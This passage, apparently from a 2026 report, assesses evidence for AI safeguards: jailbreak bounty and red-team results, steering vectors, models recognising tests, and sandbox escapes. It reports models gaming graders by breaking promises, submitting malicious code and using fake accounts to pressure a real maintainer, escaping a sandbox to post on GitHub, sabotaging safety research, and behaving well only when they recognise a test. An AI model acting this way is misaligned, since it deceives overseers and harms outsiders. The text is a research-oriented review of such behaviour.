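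The same thing had happened in image classification. Researchers discovered that altering an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and others published defences at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues cite papers by Athalye and others in 2018 and by Tramèr and others in 2020 as part of a long record in which variants of simple, known attacks broke those defences. Training on a fixed set of altered images did not help for long. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used.

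Algorithms that needed little computation could find weaknesses in image classifiers far better than people could. Nobody has an equally reliable algorithm for language models, so the result of a test depends heavily on who is attacking and how long they keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. They would count a defence as broken whether it failed in a minute or after a month of expert work. They assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and when they attacked the filters, they gave their program access to each filter's confidence score, which a company could keep secret. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

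### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were not among the 12 defences, have the best public evidence of any jailbreak defence. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a set of written rules describing what the system should block and allow. In chemistry, for example, the system should explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model then writes many example requests and answers for each rule, and Anthropic uses these to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

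Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted covered all ten questions. One seemed to at first, but only because a programming error let users see a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

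The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version and tested it on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

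People spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was too strict to use, but the practical version was tested only on a fixed list of attacks. The 86% figure shows that the listed attacks worked against an ordinary model, which makes this a better test than most of those that Nasr and colleagues criticised. However, the test could not show what a determined person would do to the practical version.

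People later attacked a practical version and got through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk jailbreaks against it, meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four drew answers to all eight and took an average of 27 hours to find.

Anthropic then changed the design in three steps. It began checking each answer together with the request that prompted it, since an answer can look harmless by itself. To save money, it next used a cheap classifier to check everything and a more expensive one to check only what the cheap one flagged. Finally it replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the activations that the main model produces anyway. People attacked each version:

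| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost of the classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Answer checked with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are well established, because a company can measure computing costs and refusals on its own traffic. The improvement in security is less certain, as it depends on very small counts. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the newest version were no better than that, the chance of finding one or none would be:

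e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A 12% chance is too high to rule out luck. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attackers build on what they have already tried, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards along the way.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the newest version in about 1,700 hours of attacks. That is encouraging, but a bounty programme only tests what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend. They had not found a universal jailbreak for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

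### Expert attackers at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team of expert attackers and works with the leading companies to test their safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

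However, the time needed to break a model had increased greatly. AISI compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues would have counted both models as broken.

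The improvement did not extend to every model or every subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the team, said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The time needed to break recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A developer's claim that its model resists jailbreaks may therefore hold for biological misuse but not for most other harmful requests.

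Greater capability alone does not make models much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains in resistance mainly to companies' work on classifiers and additional training. This is fairly good evidence that the safeguards have some effect, since otherwise resistance should have increased wherever capability did.

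Expert hours are a rough measure, as Davies admits. The 40-fold increase comes from two models and one team, and it partly reflects the difference between looking up a known jailbreak and inventing one. The team's methods also improve, so seven hours of work may amount to a stronger attack than it did the year before. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique could replace much of the expert's time with computing time.

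### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They finished testing all 1,500 on the flagship models of four companies in July 2026.

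The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests in each area. Combinations that worked at least half the time went on to another 24 requests, and those that did so again went on to the full 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

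| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200, if one exists |

These results partly answer the objection that a low score may reflect weak attacks. The same combinations that failed against Claude and GPT worked hundreds of times against two other flagship models, so they were not weak in general. Something Anthropic and OpenAI do must account for the difference, and Timm and colleagues think it is more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

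But the researchers deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's answers, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

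AISI's work suggests how much difference an adaptive attacker can make. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. About a month later, Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest public model, and found no universal jailbreak in any area. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because hacking tips may fall short of what FAR.AI counts as a universal jailbreak. But together they make it unwise to conclude that no universal jailbreak exists because Timm and colleagues found none.

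### Where the $14,200 comes from

In outline, FAR.AI's more detailed estimate multiplies three quantities:

cost ≈ price of one attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts needed to test each combination

The attacker in this calculation tries combinations in random order, testing each on a few requests and any promising one on about 100 more to check that it is reliable. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates. If ten successful combinations are all variations on one idea, the attacker has only one weakness to find, which will take longer than finding the first of ten separate weaknesses.

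When no combination works, the middle quantity is unknown, so the researchers apply the reasoning behind the 3/n bound for clean tests. After 1,000 random combinations fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 work. Someone drawing from the same collection should therefore expect to try at least about 330 before finding one that works. Multiplying by the other costs gives the $14,200.

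This figure depends mainly on how long the researchers searched. It is the same for every case where they found nothing, whether the model was Claude or Grok. If they had tried ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times higher, even though the models were the same. It also applies only to an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's collection. One with a better method might spend much less.

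The lower prices also depend on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's summary puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 at $24, calculated by dividing the researchers' spending by the number of jailbreaks they found. The more detailed estimate is $206, or $954 for an attacker who tests every combination in full. All three figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The models ranked in the same order under every method and setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

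The automatic grader's errors also affect the counts. Timm and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed about 24% of real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses can't have been quite even, because ten biology jailbreaks did qualify against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that none of the four flagship models had a universal jailbreak in biology is less certain than it looks. The grader's errors probably matter less for Claude and GPT overall, since people who read 100 responses from an earlier version of each found no successes that it had missed.

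### What the cost leaves out

How much harm a safeguard prevents depends only partly on how hard it is to break. Suppose that 100 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. Ninety-five of them give up within an hour, and five are willing to spend a week. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break will stop the 95. If none of the 95 had the skill or equipment to use the answers, and the other five did, the safeguard has prevented almost nothing. If the people who could use the answers are among the 95, it may have prevented a catastrophe. The safeguard takes seven hours to break in both cases, and nobody has good data on which case is closer to the truth.

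A state or a well-funded group could easily spend $14,200 or a day of an expert's time, so the safeguards mainly protect against people with little money or skill. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack. That is a reason to think the safeguards stop some people, but AISI hasn't published a measurement of how many.

An attacker can also choose another model. If breaking Claude costs more than $14,200 and breaking Grok costs $58, then making Claude ten times harder to break will do little to stop an attacker who can get good enough help from Grok. The added protection matters more if Claude can give help that Grok cannot. The harm that one company's safeguard prevents therefore depends on which models other companies sell and how well they protect them.

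AISI's expert spent seven hours finding the jailbreak, but anyone who later gets hold of it can use it with almost no effort until the company fixes the weakness. The speed of the fix may therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

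A successful jailbreak may not help the attacker much. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct, and AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk. Jailbreaks can also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut a model's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. However, Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it to limit what attackers gain.

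Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate harm from jailbreak results. Their reasoning resembles the earlier example of a ten-step cyberattack, but concerns a weapons project. They assumed that the attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps and partial information for the rest, which is roughly what their most successful participant achieved. For a long enough project, the attacker's chance of success falls by several orders of magnitude. They offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. If an attacker already knows how to do the difficult steps, or can look them up, the chance of success would fall much less.

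The cost to break can also understate a safeguard's strength. FAR.AI's estimates include the price of running the model but not the risk of being caught. Some companies look for malicious users and ban them, and a person who sends thousands of suspicious requests about nerve agents may attract attention long before finding a jailbreak. Someone planning an attack might well worry more about being caught than about spending a few hundred dollars.

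AISI's case for these safeguards does not depend on their lasting forever. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only the best-protected models have today will later be available in models with little protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and easy to misuse, giving governments and companies time to prepare. A developer can't tell how long the delay will last from how much effort a jailbreak takes, because the delay also depends on how soon someone releases an equally capable model without the safeguard.

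## Can steering be judged if the model recognises the test?

Jailbreak tests measure what a user can get out of a model. Developers also need to know how a model will act on its own, for instance when it finds a chance to cheat during a long task. Steering is one way to change that behaviour, but if the model can recognise a test, it is hard to tell whether the change is real.

### How a steering vector works

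To build a steering vector, a researcher collects two contrasting sets of text. One might contain deceptive answers to a list of questions and the other truthful answers to the same questions. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average of h(x) over deceptive texts − average of h(x) over truthful texts

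As before, h(x) is the layer's hidden state for a text x, and v is the steering vector. The researcher then adds a multiple of v to the layer's activations whenever the model runs:

h′ = h + λv

A positive λ should make the model more deceptive and a negative λ less so. If a layer had only two numbers, and deceptive texts averaged (3, 1) and truthful texts (1, 1), the vector would be the difference, (2, 0). With λ = −0.5, an activation of (3, 1) would become (2, 1), halfway to the truthful average. A real layer has thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

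Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer can switch it off at any time, so it is easy to try. But the subtraction always produces a vector, v, even if the model has no single direction that corresponds to deception. If the deceptive answers were also longer, v will partly represent length, and subtracting it may only shorten the model's answers.

### How reliably steering works

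Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that for some concepts, accidental biases accounted for much of how well steering worked on a given input. Many vectors still worked when the prompts changed, but for several concepts a reasonable rewording made steering fail. A developer who tests a vector on one style of prompt therefore can't assume that it works on others.

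Later work looked for warning signs that a researcher can check before using a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two. The first is whether the individual pairs of texts agree. Each pair gives its own difference in activations, dᵢ, and v is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between them and v:

agreement = average over i of cos(dᵢ, v)

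The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose there are 100 pairs and every difference has the same length. Agreement is 1 if the differences all point the same way and about 0.1 if they point in unrelated directions, but even then the researcher gets a vector that looks like any other. The second sign is how cleanly the activations for the two sets of text separate into two clusters. Higher values of both went with more successful steering.

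Researchers can also get a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that people can name. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple alternatives steered models better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later showed that sparse autoencoders can perform nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that the benchmark uses for reference, if labelled examples are used to choose and label the features. The earlier failure was therefore partly a failure to pick the right features. This may help a developer who has good examples of the behaviour they want to steer, but good examples of a model scheming against its developer are scarce.

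These studies measure whether steering produces the intended change in a model's output. A safety team also has to know what else changed. A vector that reduces deception might also make a model worse at spotting deception by others, and a benchmark that scores only the intended effect would not detect this.

In the work it has described on its recent Claude models, Anthropic used steering for research and testing. This is less demanding than using it to protect the public, because researchers choose the inputs and can discard a vector that does nothing. Steering a model in public use would mean relying on the vector for millions of untested inputs.

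### When good behaviour is a response to the test

Suppose a developer steers a model against deception, and it then deceives people less often in tests. The steering vector may have made the model more honest, or it may have made it more likely to recognise the test and behave well for that reason. The same doubt applies to any safeguard that works by changing how a model behaves, including ordinary safety training.

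A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let b be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, and let r be the share of test runs in which it does. If the model never misbehaves once it recognises a test, the testers will observe a rate of:

q = (1 − r)b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. If the first version never recognises the test, the observed rate will be 10%. If the next version recognises it in 90% of runs, the observed rate will drop to 1%. The developer will see a tenfold improvement, although the new version acts just as badly as the old one when it doesn't suspect a test.

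Outside testers had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025 and called its most aligned model yet. The model showed low rates of deception, but according to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests.

Anthropic decided that some test results for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, were not worth reporting in full. The tests put the model in contrived situations where it could blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that in all three situations the model often said it was being tested. Because the tests were many variants of the same three stories, the company expected that the model also recognised the test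 in runs where it didn't say so.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried to remove Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, to see how the model behaved without it. The model's *System Card* (2025), which is Anthropic's published account of the safety tests, describes experiments with honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and with longer conversations in which an automated auditor probed the model.

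The researchers first looked for internal features that had changed during training. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The same features became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers used steering to suppress these features, the model spoke much less often about being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

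This is better evidence than a count of how often the model mentions tests, because a model might remark that a scenario looks fake and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic changed the features while keeping the scenario the same, and in some cases the model's behaviour changed. At least some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on those features.

The steered model may not have behaved as it would in real use. A feature for suspicious content is useful outside tests, for example when a model reads a fraudulent invoice. Suppressing it may make the model more gullible in general, so it might go along with a bad plan that it would have questioned in a real office. The increase in misbehaviour would then overstate how much test recognition had reduced it.

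Steering with a random vector of the same size can help show whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing test recognition or from disturbing the model in general. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of runs without steering and in 8% when researchers suppress its test recognition. If the random vector raises the rate to 7%, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model. If the rate stays at 2%, the increase probably comes from suppressing test recognition. Some doubt remains, because the suppression may also affect closely related concepts, such as caution about fraud, which a random vector is unlikely to disturb.

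A result of no change is also hard to interpret. It may mean that test recognition was harmless, or that the steering removed only the model's remarks about tests and left the recognition in place. The drop in remarks can't show which explanation is right, because a model can stop mentioning that it recognises a test and still act on that recognition.

### Test recognition in later models

The problem has grown since then. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the rate was highest in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. A test of whether a model will resist shutdown has to offer it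 an unusual opportunity to do so, which reveals that it is a test.

Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. That is reassuring about Sonnet 5, but the finding comes from the same kinds of experiment whose reliability is in question.

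Models can also recognise a grader, the automated process that scores their answers, without mentioning it. Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, including cases where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. Anthropic also steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as evidence that models condition their behaviour on what a grader rewards. The lower scores fit that reading, because a model that had been gaming the grader should earn less once it stops. But scores would also fall if the steering simply made the model worse at its tasks.

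Steering leads to a regress. Developers use it to suppress a model's recognition of a test so that they can check a safeguard, but then they have to check the steering too. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for their own method, which changes a model's beliefs by training it further, and suggest that it may also apply to steering. In both cases, researchers alter a model and draw conclusions about the unaltered one. Those conclusions are valid only if the researchers changed nothing else that matters.

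### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked where this sensitivity to graders comes from. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that a grader scores highly. A model will score well if it does what its developers want, but also if it works out what the grader rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model act identically and no ordinary test can distinguish them.

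To solve this, the researchers made the two aims conflict. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional situation in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

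The researchers did not simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

Both copies then got the same coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work. The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training:

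| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. It was less honest in the first condition, where the leadership wanted honesty, than in the second, where the leadership wanted a finished task. If it had cared mainly about its developers' wishes, the reverse would have been true. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, then made the commitment and broke it.

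The difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. On the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate a lot, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. That shared content would affect the two copies alike, so it can't easily explain why the difference between them grew from 16 points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

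Højmark and colleagues also have a partial answer to the regress. Before using their method on o3, they tried it on models with known aims, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. The method usually identified the right aim, though the model trained to please users still seemed to favour the grader in three of four tests. They then applied it to a model from another group, Redwood Research. That model had learned to cheat at coding tasks by editing the tests, and its average shift towards the grader's preferences on one set of short tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

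Researchers can validate steering in the same way, by training a model to show a known bad behaviour only outside tests and then checking whether steering brings it out during a test. Success would show that steering works on that model. But a preference that researchers train in quickly may be shallower than one that develops over a long training run, as Højmark and colleagues concede about their own models.

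The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was weaker on two of the four main tests. The versions of o3 examined had received no safety training, so the 87% does not estimate how often a released product breaks its promises. The experiment does establish that reinforcement learning can make a model much more responsive to its grader, and that a developer would not see this in the model's scores.

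### Training against scheming

This matters for training a model not to scheme, which is one of the most direct safeguards against misbehaviour. A scheming model hides its actions from its developers while pursuing an aim they do not share. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of such training, led by Bronson Schoen, whose models included the same early and late versions of o3.

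One of its results, as Højmark and colleagues summarise it, is that the training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They regard this as preliminary support for a worrying explanation. When a developer penalises a model for covert behaviour, the model may learn that the behaviour is wrong, or that graders look for it in similar situations. In the second case, the training changes the model's conduct only where it expects a grader.

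Both explanations predict a lower rate of covert actions after such training, so the rate alone can't show which is correct. Performance in unfamiliar situations is more useful, because a model that has learned only where graders look should do worse there. But these situations must also not look like tests, and they get harder to build as models improve.

### The replay of a real incident

An accident in July 2026 gave UK AISI a rare chance to compare tests with a real incident. The institute had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created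 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. To test whether that belief explained the attack, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. When a task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

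After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have scored well for judgement on a safety test consisting only of questions, even though it went on attacking. Five other models also attacked frequently in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm, although for some the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

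The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it usually gave in its private reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
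| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks but held back mainly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 developed no attacks and usually reasoned that attacking would be wrong.

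The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. AISI says the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

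### How much recognition would it take?

The formula for recognised tests gives some idea of what recognition alone would have to do. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, so by the 3/n rule its true rate in these scenarios is probably below 1%. Suppose it is really as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, with b at 60%, and holds back only when it recognises a test. Then:

(1 − r) × 60% ≤ 1%, which gives r ≥ 98%

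The model would have to recognise the test in at least 98% of runs. That rate is high but possible, since models don't always write down their suspicions. The calculation also treats the 300 runs as independent, although they were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

An explanation that combines better training with recognition of the test is much less demanding. If better training had cut b from 60% to 10%, recognition in 90% of runs would account for the rest of the drop. Opus 5.5 would then be a real improvement on Mythos 5, but would still attack strangers in one in ten such situations if it believed they were real. The results make it likely that something improved, but they can't show that the remaining danger is small.

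Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, but a test can still exaggerate the danger if a model attacks because it treats its surroundings as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its 32% rate in the test is hard to translate into a rate for real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said this when it was dealing with real people, and the reasons it gave often did not support the conclusion. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fictional, though many human programmers keep such a file. OpenAI has also found models describing their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its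 internal use. If a model can mistake real people for fictional ones, its belief that it was being tested is a poor reason to discount an attack.

In an earlier round of work, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models had recognised the test. It also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Test recognition is a less likely explanation for this second result, because recognising a test would be a strange reason to sabotage more.

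Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. This weakens one possible defence of the good results, which is that a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will also behave well in real use if it suspects tests everywhere. The defence would be fair for a model that could not tell the difference, and recognition would then act as a kind of safeguard.

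## What can be known about a sandbox before it fails?

Test recognition should not be a problem for a sandbox, because a sandbox has to contain the model whatever the model tries to do. Engineers can also read a sandbox's settings line by line, which nobody can do with a model's weights. But they need to know that no sequence of actions lets the model escape, and they can check only some sequences.

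### The guarantee

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. OpenAI turns off their internet access for some tasks.

Complete isolation would make many tasks impossible. For example, a model that writes software has to install other software, so engineers connect the sandbox to a service that supplies it. A flaw in any such service may give the model a way out.

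Let A be all the sequences of actions that the model could find, and E all those that lead outside. The sandbox is secure against that model if the two sets have nothing in common:

A ∩ E = ∅

Engineers try to leave as few escape routes from a sandbox as possible, but they can't list all the ones that remain, because some depend on flaws that nobody has discovered. Models can also use more of these routes as they improve, so a sandbox can become insecure without anyone changing it.

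### Reviews, testers and past records

In a design review, engineers trace everything the sandbox can reach and ask what would happen if each part failed. They may find a forgotten connection or an account with too many permissions, but they are unlikely to find an undiscovered flaw in another company's software. The sandbox may also differ from the design they reviewed. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by US Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a Meta model reached the internet and hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its environment.

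Hired testers attack the sandbox as it actually exists. If they fail to get out, the value of that result depends, as with jailbreaks, on their skill and the time they spent. Suppose a skilled person would need 5,000 hours on average to find a certain flaw, and the testers work for 500. Their chance of finding it is:

1 − e^(−500/5,000) ≈ 10%

Now suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 agents in the sandbox for a day, each as good at this work as one tester. Together they work 24,000 hours, and the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 99%. If the agents can communicate, one that finds the flaw can share it with the rest. The calculation overstates their chance by treating their searches as independent, but it also assumes they are no more skilled and no faster than a tester.

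A record of past use covers far more hours than any team of testers could work. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs without an escape would put the escape rate below 0.03% if future runs resemble past ones and someone would have noticed an escape, but neither condition is safe to assume. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report from Qianlong, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs in July and August and disclosed three incidents in which models had escaped. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

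### When the model is a better attacker than the testers

Let T be the sequences of actions that the testers could find. If they try all of them and none leads outside, the sandbox is secure against any model whose abilities fall within theirs:

A ⊆ T and T ∩ E = ∅, so A ∩ E = ∅

Once the model can find a route that the testers could not, A is no longer contained in T and the conclusion no longer follows. The testers' report is still accurate, but it covers attackers weaker than the model now in the sandbox.

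Persistence, like skill, can get a model out of a sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models that ran into the limits of a sandbox would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted them on the public site GitHub. The lack of escapes by earlier models had therefore been evidence mainly that they gave up easily.

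A laboratory could test a sandbox with the model it is meant to contain, so that the tester's skill matches the attacker's. But the model might recognise the test and hold back, and a later model may be stronger. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Evidence about a sandbox therefore needs a date and the name of the strongest model it applies to.

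Evidence that a sandbox is secure would go out of date even if models did not change. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident warns that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because engineers keep changing their systems and several unrelated changes can together create a security gap.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

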